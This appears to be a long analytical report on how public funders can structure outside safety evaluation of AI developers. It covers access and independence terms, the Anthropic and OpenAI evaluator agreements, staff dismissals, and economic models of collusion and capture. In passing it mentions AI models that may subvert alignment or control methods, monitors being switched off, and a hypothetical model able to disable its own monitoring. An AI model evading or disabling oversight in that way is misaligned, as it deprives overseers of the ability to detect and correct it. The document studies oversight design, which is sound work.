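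Whoever holds the power to delay a release also needs protection from dismissal. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee had this power, which places it above the managers who run the launch. But the committee depends on employees for much of what it knows, so it will seldom delay a launch if worried staff stay silent. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed wrote to the committee that their former colleagues had become afraid, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals.

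Required approval changes management's incentives more than the other protections do. A budget rule is easier to write into a public contract. The two work better together, because approval from a team with no chips would mean little.

### When outside work replaces the developer's own

A safety contractor's work doesn't come out of the developer's internal budget, but the developer can respond by doing less safety work itself, so the contractor adds most to the total when the developer was doing little. In the computing example, a laboratory that earns 1 per unit of capability wants 16 units of safety work in total. If a public funder pays a contractor for 10 equally useful units, the laboratory does only 6 of its own, and the total stays at 16. If the laboratory earns 2 per unit, it wants only 4 units, so it stops doing its own safety work and the total rises from 4 to 10.

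Outside checking can have the same effect on how careful a developer is. Suppose a developer misses 10% of the flaws in its model and an outside checker catches half of those.

| Situation | Flaws the developer misses | Flaws left after the check |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 10% | 10% |
| Checker, developer equally careful | 10% | 5% |
| Checker, developer relaxes | 20% | 10% |
| Checker, developer relaxes further | 30% | 15% |
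| Checker, developer takes more care | 6% | 3% |

If the checker catches half the flaws, the benefit disappears once the developer misses twice as many as before. The developer would have to miss every flaw to cancel the benefit of a checker who catches 90%. Relaxation may also do less damage than the table implies if a lazier developer mostly misses easy flaws, which the checker is more likely to catch. If the checker caught 90% of the extra flaws in the third row, 6% would remain instead of 10%.

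### When a finding makes the developer more careful

How a developer changes its safety spending depends on how much it loses when the checker finds a flaw. Let H be the developer's loss when a flaw reaches customers, and D its loss when the checker finds the flaw first. Without a checker, catching a flaw early saves the developer H. If the checker catches a share d of the flaws that the developer misses, catching one early saves (1 − d)H + dD on average. This is more than H only if D is greater than H.

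Suppose H is 10 and d is one half. If a finding leads only to a quick repair that costs 2, early care is worth 6 per flaw, down from 10, and the developer has reason to relax. If a finding delays the release at a cost of 30, early care is worth 20, up from 10, and the developer should look harder for flaws before the checker arrives. In this model, a better checker strengthens whichever response the cost of a finding already produces.

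H is the developer's loss, which may be far smaller than society's. The developer loses a good deal from a bug that annoys paying customers, so it already looks for such bugs and may look less hard if someone else is looking too. It loses less from a flaw that harms strangers, so even a modest delay when an outside check finds one could make it more careful. Outside checks are therefore less likely to reduce the developer's own effort on the dangers that a public funder has most reason to worry about, provided that a finding sets the developer back in some way.

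The same delay gives the developer a reason to hide flaws from the checker, which lowers d. A delay long enough to make the developer more careful could also lead it to hide more flaws.

### Sagan on redundancy

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, described three ways that adding guards might fail to make nuclear sites more secure. An added guard may be an insider who helps a thief. Guards may shirk because each assumes that another will notice trouble. And an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

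A developer that shirks tests the same model less carefully and misses a larger share of its flaws. A developer that overcompensates might test as carefully as before but train a riskier model, or release it to more people, because outsiders will check it. If the riskier model has twice as many flaws, a checker who catches half of those the developer missed only brings the number of remaining flaws back to what it was before the split. A funder that monitored only the developer's testing effort would miss this overcompensation.

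Sagan's argument rests on reasoning and historical cases, so it shows how redundancy can fail without showing how often it does.

### What happens when inspectors arrive

*Lean Back or Lean Forward?* (Cymek, Truckenmüller and Onnasch, 2023) measured shirking directly. Participants looked for faults in pictures of circuit boards, some alone and others after a robot had marked the faults it found. Of five faults that the robot had missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average and people working with the robot found 3.3. But the people working with the robot checked second and faced no penalty for a miss, whereas a developer works first and may be penalized for what the next party finds.

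Workplace inspections are closer to that situation. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied random inspections of workplaces in dangerous industries in California. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4%, and the cost of injuries by 26%, compared with similar firms not chosen for inspection. Because the choice was random, earlier improvements at the inspected firms are unlikely to explain the difference. The inspectors could order changes and impose fines, so the study supports inspection backed by enforcement.

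More inspection doesn't always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with an environmental regulator in India that doubled the rate of inspections at some factories, but compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections went to factories at random and found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator chose itself, and the regulator reserved heavy penalties for extreme cases. Most factories therefore faced little additional risk of a heavy penalty, which fits the condition that D must exceed H.

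None of these studies measured how careful an AI developer was before and after an outside check. A funder could collect that evidence by having the developer list the flaws it knows about before each outside test, then tracking what share of all the flaws found were missing from the list. If that share rose over several models, it would suggest that the developer had become less careful, though it could also mean that the checkers had improved. To separate the two explanations, the funder could have the checkers rerun an old set of tests on each new model.

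## Access and independence for outside safety contractors

An outside safety contractor makes a developer more careful only if the contractor can find flaws and is free to report them. Both depend on the terms the developer sets. Access is what the contractor may see and use inside the developer's operation. Independence is the contractor's freedom to reach and publish conclusions the developer would dislike.

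### The access ladder

A contractor's access can be roughly ranked by level. Each level usually includes the access from the level below and lets the contractor answer a further question.

| Rung | What the contractor can examine | A question it can now answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | The answers any customer gets | Will the product help with a cyberattack? |
| Unreleased model | A version that is not yet on sale or is only for internal use | Is the next release more dangerous than the last? |
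| Checkpoints and reasoning records | Copies saved during training and the raw chain of thought | When did a bad habit begin, and did the model's reasoning reveal it? |
| Internal documents | Test results, monitoring records and the developer's written case that the model is safe | Does the evidence support the developer's claims? |
| Staff | Explanations and doubts that nobody wrote down | Which problems has the contractor overlooked? |
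| Employee-like access | Internal tools and everyday conversation, without a separate request for each item | Does the company keep its safety commitments in its daily work? |

An embedded evaluator is supposed to have the highest level of access. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects such evaluators to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind those models and speak directly to employees.

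Most outside testing happens on lower rungs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. Time is a separate limit from the six rungs, so a contractor who works in the building for two days may learn less than one who has a login for two months.

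Who picks the material also matters. Suppose a developer has 50 internal safety tests, 10 of them badly designed, and lets a contractor review 20. If the contractor draws the 20 at random, the chance of seeing none of the bad ones is about 0.3%, but a developer that picks the 20 itself can make sure the contractor sees none of them.

### Four tests of independence

A funder can test a contractor's independence by asking who pays it, who selects and dismisses it, who controls what it publishes, and what personal ties it has to the developer.

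Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and let it use their models for free.

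A developer can select individuals as well as organisations. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will assess OpenAI's alignment tests, but OpenAI must first approve each member of the team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those grounds are sensible, but an outsider could not easily tell whether OpenAI had used them to keep out a critic. A developer can also dismiss a contractor quietly by not renewing its agreement.

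A developer can control publication by requiring its approval, removing passages or causing delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, one of which was time to fix findings before publication. A good reason for the delay is that attackers can use an unrepaired flaw. A funder could accept the delay if the contract sets a date after which the contractor may publish whether or not the developer has fixed the flaw.

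Personal ties include shares, friendships and the hope of a job. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. A cooling-off period usually puts temporary limits on where someone may work after an assignment ends.

A contractor can be financially independent of an AI developer and still depend on it for access. Transluce, for example, takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI decides how much Transluce sees.

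On October 14, 2026, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR wrote that evaluators experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have the same code and infrastructure access as an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones, which quotes this passage, adds that METR meant this access to include training code and the company's simulation tools.

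### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

According to CNA, Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, and METR is the only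 one so far.

Anthropic has given six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may tell them whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

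These terms come close to METR's proposals. The largest gap is access to information about architecture, which can directly affect safety. For instance, OpenAI's recent change of architecture seems to have made its models' reasoning harder to follow. METR's team might notice a similar effect in an Anthropic model but be unable to learn its cause.

The right to comment on redactions is useful even though the redacted evidence stays hidden. Suppose METR writes that Anthropic removed the main evidence for a warning about its monitoring, and that the removal was unjustified. Readers would then know that the evidence exists, what it concerns and that METR objected. They would learn much less from an unexplained black bar, and nothing from a cut that left no mark.

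Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chooses its reviewers and sets the limits of their work, which a bank can't do with its examiners. For example, Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. This gives SecureBio an incentive to produce a review that Anthropic considers reasonable.

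### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire differ in scope. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. In a footnote that Mother Jones quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that the first assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October.

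Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in more detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. The table compares both with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Details of the limits on Apollo's access come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

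| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed claims about subversion, for specific models and periods | Selected alignment tests, a few models and many past transcripts |
| Contact with staff | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
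| What the developer may hold back | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | Material that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed list, though Transluce may ask for more |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Transluce's own report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
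| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

The agreements differ most in how they treat unforeseen problems. METR can follow a problem at Anthropic anywhere except into the three closed categories, while the assessors at OpenAI begin with a defined question and have to ask for anything outside it. OpenAI's arrangement may be enough to find out whether a particular test works, but it is poorly suited to discovering a danger that neither side thought of when they signed.

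Transluce's redaction terms cover "non-public information", which includes almost everything an assessor learns inside a company, so OpenAI could in principle ask Transluce to remove most of its evidence. Apollo's terms give it more protection on paper, because they rule out redactions made only because a finding looks bad. But an unwelcome finding about training will often contain confidential details too, so OpenAI would usually have a permitted reason to redact it.

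Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but can publish findings only about released ones. An internal-only model can be more capable and less safe than any released model, so the public could miss the most important result. The complete findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. A public funder would want to receive the unredacted report.

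### What employees tell an assessor

Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing information based on what employees said in conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. If Apollo had access to the monitor's records, it could look for the gap and publish what it found. Without access, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could still report that it could not support a conclusion about monitoring, but readers would not learn about the missing week.

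The rule has some merit, because engineers misremember, repeat rumours and sometimes have grudges, and a published mistake could be unfair to the company. But the rule also restricts the use of facts that only people know, which are the main reason for talking to staff.

If an employee who is not on the approved contact list gets in touch, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Such an employee therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo without the company's knowledge. The private interviews METR has called for would solve that problem, and Anthropic's terms come closer to allowing them because any employee may talk to the METR team.

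### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Critics said the November agreements fell short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who had objected to the limits on talking to staff and reading their messages, also thought the scopes were very narrow. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly retreating from it. Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners and was glad the work was happening, but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI makes the final decision on much of what the assessors may investigate.

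OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said that assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to safety claims. The company told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not yet on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they have learned informally.

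The critics are right about the wording of the promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees with them and states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It is harder to judge whether the narrower access will do harm. METR and Redwood Research found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week pilot in which company staff accompanied them on site and their borrowed computers never left the premises. So a contractor with a clear question can do good work with access some way below the highest level.

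Anthropic and OpenAI agree that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluations in general, and it covers independence, access and transparency. METR's staff contributed to it, according to METR (2025), and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. A funder could require every contractor to do the same, which would make agreements with different laboratories easier to compare.

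The OpenAI agreements leave little time for results before the end of 2026. Transluce's six-week period runs from early December into January, and Transluce plans to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo's four-month period cannot end before mid-March.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak coordinated with METR.

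OpenAI accused three safety researchers it had fired of mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Mowshowitz quotes the accusation and the report in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, along with OpenAI's claim that the misconduct went further.

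The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI gave no details when it objected to his communication with METR, and put nothing in writing. According to The Indian Express, he believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

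On October 9, OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found clear violations of its policies and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, but declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the full statement, in which OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

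An outsider cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company is entitled to enforce its rules on confidential information, and it may have evidence that it cannot show. But a vague charge of mishandling information would also be a convenient way to remove someone for other reasons. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It counts in OpenAI's favour that six weeks later it announced a new agreement with METR, though a narrower one than METR had wanted.

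An agreement between a developer and a contractor protects the contractor's right to ask questions, but the employee who answers them takes the personal risk and may not know exactly what the rules allow.

Anthropic's instruction to its staff reduces that uncertainty, because an employee can treat a METR researcher as a colleague, with only three exceptions to remember. A public funder could write a similar list of exceptions into its contract. It could also require someone outside the company to review any dismissal based on an employee's contact with a safety contractor.

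### Does deeper access cost a contractor its independence?

One general objection to embedded evaluators is that deeper access may leave them less free to report what they find. The developer grants that access voluntarily and can withdraw it, so a contractor that wants to be invited back will avoid giving offence. The developer also attaches confidentiality terms, which keep part of what the contractor learns from the public.

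The claim that access is voluntary and revocable is largely correct. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge gives no particular evaluator a right to continued access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" outside access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

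Deep access comes with confidentiality terms that vary considerably. After their pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the two groups could not disclose the redactions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, so the public has to rely on that statement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, by contrast, four companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

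Under Anthropic's tiers, METR has the deepest access and can publish without permission, while SecureBio has the narrowest access and needs permission to publish. A contractor therefore doesn't always have to give up freedom to publish to get access. A developer that trusts an evaluator may be willing to grant both deeper access and more freedom to publish.

The more a contractor stands to lose, the more it will avoid offending the developer. Suppose that publishing a moderately critical finding is worth 3 to a contractor, in reputation and in the satisfaction of doing its job, and that there is a 0.25 probability that the developer responds by ending the contractor's access. If the access is shallow and worth 2, the expected loss is 0.5, and the contractor publishes. If the access is deep and worth 20, the expected loss is 5, and the contractor softens the finding, though it would still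 publish a grave finding worth 10. Moderate criticism, such as a doubt about whether the developer's evidence is good enough, is therefore most at risk.

METR has published criticism of that kind. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used the model. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator, so in this case, at least, METR did not lose its role as an evaluator by criticizing the company publicly.

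The case is encouraging but may not be typical. METR is well known, and Anthropic gains credibility from an evaluator that has criticised it before. A smaller contractor has less credibility to offer and may be hoping for promotion to a higher tier or, like Transluce, for a larger second assessment. Outsiders also cannot tell how many findings evaluators softened before publication.

A legal right of access would prevent the developer from taking access away. In the example, the chance of losing access would fall to zero, so the contractor would publish the moderate finding too. The right would not have to cover every rung. If the law guaranteed access worth 12 of the 20, the contractor would risk only the remaining 8, for an expected loss of 2, and would still publish. The law would probably still keep trade secrets and details that could help an attacker confidential.

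Such a right would work only if it belonged to a particular contractor or to a third party that chooses the contractor. If the law merely required a developer to admit some qualified evaluator, the developer could replace a troublesome evaluator with a more lenient one as easily as before.

A public funder can get much of the same protection without new legislation. It can make payment conditional on access for a contractor it names, and reserve the power to replace that contractor. The right of access would last only as long as the funding contract. The funder should also make sure this right covers internal versions of the model, since a developer may use those for months before delivering anything.

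## Collusion and capture

A contractor with secure access and the right to publish may still withhold or soften what it finds. If it does so under a hidden agreement, in return for something from the developer, the two have colluded. A checker can also be captured without any agreement, by gradually adopting the interests or views of the people it checks.

Suppose a tester learns that a model can switch off its own monitoring. A tester who leaves this out of the report because the developer hinted at a larger contract next year has colluded. If he leaves it out because six months among the developer's engineers have convinced him that the problem is minor and that they will soon fix it, he has been captured. The report looks the same to readers in both cases. The funder could outbid the developer to prevent collusion, but paying a captured tester to be honest wouldn't help because he already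 thinks he is being honest.

### The price of silence

The standard theory of collusion comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), which adds a supervisor to the usual pair of principal and agent. The agent works in conditions that may be good or bad, and in good conditions can produce an ordinary result with little effort. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the conditions and sometimes learns nothing. Nobody can forge proof, but the supervisor can hide it and claim to have found nothing.

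An agent who is coasting will pay the supervisor to hide the proof. An agent who faces bad conditions wants the principal to see proof of them, so nobody hides it. A supervisor who is open to deals therefore reports only the evidence that helps the agent. Tirole shows that the principal can do no better than to write contracts that make these deals not worth making. Under such contracts, the supervisor must earn at least as much for reporting damaging proof as the agent would offer for hiding it.

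In the running case, the contractor is the supervisor and the proof is evidence of a serious flaw. Suppose the finding would cost the developer $100 million in delays and repairs. The developer would then give up almost $100 million to bury it. But a secret favour usually loses value in the transfer, because it has to take a form such as an overpriced consulting project and no court will enforce the bargain. If the contractor receives 30% of what the developer gives up, the best possible offer is worth $30 million to the contractor. Honest reporting must therefore be worth at least $30 million more to the contractor than silence.

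The funder could instead have someone re-check the contractor's work and threaten a penalty for hidden flaws. The less likely the re-check is to expose a flaw, the larger the penalty has to be.

| Chance that a re-check exposes the hidden flaw | Penalty needed to outweigh a $30 million favour |
|---|---|
| 10% | $300 million |
| 25% | $120 million |
| 50% | $60 million |
| 100% | $30 million |

Few safety contractors could pay such sums. METR, a comparatively rich non-profit, raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. If a court could take all of that, the threat would deter collusion only if a re-check had at least a 42% chance of exposing the flaw. Fines could not deter a group with $5 million, since even certain exposure would cost it less than the favour was worth. Disgrace would add to the penalty, but individual staff might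 soon find other jobs.

A reward is more practical because the funder pays it only when there is something to report. If one model in twenty has a flaw of this kind, a $30 million reward costs $1.5 million per model on average. The funder can also make silence less valuable to the developer. If a finding cost the developer only $20 million, a reward of $6 million would be enough. But a developer that loses little from a finding has less reason to look for flaws before the contractor arrives.

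### Rewards and false findings

An AI tester can come close to forging evidence, which Tirole assumes a supervisor cannot do. An AI model may answer the same question differently each time, so a tester can run a scenario 500 times and publish only the single worst answer without telling an outright lie. A contractor that stands to gain $30 million has a strong reason to do this. The reward could also lead to the kind of secret payment it is meant to prevent, because the contractor could threaten to report a false finding unless the developer does it a favour.

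The funder can protect itself by paying only after a third party reproduces the flaw. Suppose a false finding passes that test 10% of the time. It then earns $3 million on average, and a penalty of about $3.3 million for a failed reproduction makes it unprofitable. That is far below the penalties in the table, because a reported flaw is much easier to check than silence. To punish silence fairly, the funder would have to find the flaw independently and show that the contractor knew about it. Otherwise, a contractor might refuse the job for fear that an honest oversight would ruin it.

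### A second auditor

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) studies a company whose internal auditor may collude with the manager. An external auditor will not collude but costs more, so the owners may do best to hire one only some of the time. A public funder could do the same by using a regular safety contractor for every model and bringing in a more expensive team at random.

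This relies on an honest second auditor. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma Model of Collusion Deterrence* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée consider auditors who might both be corrupt and set them against each other. In the running example, suppose two contractors can each prove the same flaw. The developer now has to buy both contractors' silence with the same $100 million, so at least one will receive a favour worth no more than $15 million. The funder can break the deal by offering slightly more than that to a contractor who reports a flaw the other has hidden. If both report, the funder can pay each much less, because neither could have sold its silence once the other had reported the flaw.

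Holmstrom and Milgrom advised against making two agents responsible for one task, because the principal then has to pay both for bearing the same risk. Protection from collusion is a reason to accept that expense. But shared responsibility provides this protection only if the agents don't trust each other to stay silent, and AI evaluators often know one another. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, according to an executive quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

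### Collusion between agents who share the work

Collusion can also undo the benefit of dividing the work itself. *Division of Labour and Directed Production* (Ratto and Schnedler, 2005) shows this for the case mentioned earlier, in which the principal sees only the finished product and a single agent can hide neglect of a hard task by putting extra effort into an easy one.

Suppose the hard task is to remove the cause of a model's dangerous behaviour, and the easy one is to build filters that block its worst answers. Moderate effort takes 4 units of work on the repair and 1 on the filters, while high effort on the filters takes 4. The model passes its final test if both tasks get moderate effort, or if the filters get high effort and nobody makes the repair. A single team would choose filters alone, because that takes 4 units instead of 5.

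With two teams, the funder can pay the repair team 5 and the filter team 2 if the model passes. Neither team gains by switching from moderate effort. If the repair team stops work, the model fails and the team loses its bonus. The filter team could cover for the repair team, but that would cost 3 more and earn nothing.

The two teams can still collude. The repair team can do nothing and pay the filter team 3.5 to cover for it. The model still passes, the bonuses stay the same, and each team is better off by 0.5. Ratto and Schnedler show that the funder can prevent this if the teams differ enough in ability. A very able repair team might need to spend only 2 on the real repair. Honest work would then cost the teams 3 in total, compared with 4 for deception, so they would have no gain to share. This is a reason to put the best people on the hard task and accept a less able team for the easy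 one.

No such arrangement works for agents whose interests conflict. In the earlier example, two advocates argued for and against a release, each with a bonus of about 4.17 and no expected profit. If one agrees to do nothing, the other wins 40% of the time and expects a profit of about 0.67, which they can split. Ratto and Schnedler note that opposing advocates always gain if they stop competing, whatever their abilities.

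Secret agreements need trust, which comes from dealing with the same people repeatedly. Ratto and Schnedler mention a team that keeps working together while its manager is replaced. Similarly, a government's ministers and officials may change every few years while the developer and its contractor keep dealing with each other.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when Enron, an energy company it audited, collapsed in 2001. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case as a warning. Andersen had earned millions from consulting for Enron and, according to the paper, ignored wrongdoing because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

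In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Together these fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived losing Enron, but the partner in charge of the account had far more at stake. Early in 2001, when partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards, Andersen took one of its accounting experts, Carl Bass, off Enron work after Enron complained about his objections.

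A funder should therefore ask how much the evaluators themselves, as well as their employer, depend on the developer. Accenture is a huge company, but the staff who evaluate Anthropic's models work in a much smaller unit. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. After Enron, American law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

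### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who reported to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system for two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to the new rules and leaving the rest under the old ones.

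The researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent technical staff visited a random selection of plants soon after the auditors and repeated some of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to those of the re-checks earned more.

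Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but re-checks put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Those who worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones while still understating pollution under the old ones. The false reports were therefore mainly due to the old rules rather than to a few dishonest auditors.

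Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the largest polluters made most of the cuts. They presumably did so because a truthful report could now reach a regulator with the power to punish them, which the auditors lacked. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for these audits.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes. A funder that copied only the central fund, for instance, would have no evidence that this alone would work. Measuring pollution is also easier than evaluating AI. Two competent people who sample the same chimney on the same day should get similar numbers, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model tried to deceive its users. An AI funder could re-check test scores, but re-checking judgements would be much harder.

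### Supervisors inside banks

The Gujarat reforms dealt with auditors who knowingly filed false reports. Capture is a different problem, and its best-known account concerns bank supervision, which Anthropic has cited as a model for embedded evaluators.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervisors working inside the largest American banks. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why the supervisors had missed so much. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) describes supervisors who deferred too readily to the banks and avoided confrontation because they relied on the banks' goodwill for information. One person told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks. Inside the Federal Reserve, staff feared contradicting their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened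 their findings. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to do so.

Beim relied on interviews after a disaster, when people already knew which warnings had mattered. He had no comparison group of supervisors who worked outside the banks, so he could not show that working inside them caused the deference. The problem he described remained disputed. The New York Fed placed an examiner, Carmen Segarra, at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed her the next year. She claimed that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her.

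These supervisors worked for a public body with legal powers, and the banks couldn't dismiss them or refuse them entry. If they still deferred to the banks, a private evaluator whose invitation can be withdrawn may well do the same. Rewarding evaluators for findings would help little, because a captured evaluator doesn't think there is anything to report. A new evaluator who doesn't share the same assumptions would help more.

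### Who pays AI evaluators

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid depending on developers for money. It takes no payment for evaluations. It is funded by donations and rejects any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

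The developers still give METR access and free tokens, the units in which they charge for computing. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that such benefits incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

For-profit evaluators have more to gain. Goodfire hopes to sell to several developers. It now works on OpenAI's models, although OpenAI's rival Anthropic bought a stake in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the evaluators' standard AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose this stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the work. He contrasts this with the rules for American heart-disease guidelines, which let a panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. A competitor's stake could bias an evaluator towards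 criticism, so a funder has to guard against exaggerated findings as well as hidden ones.

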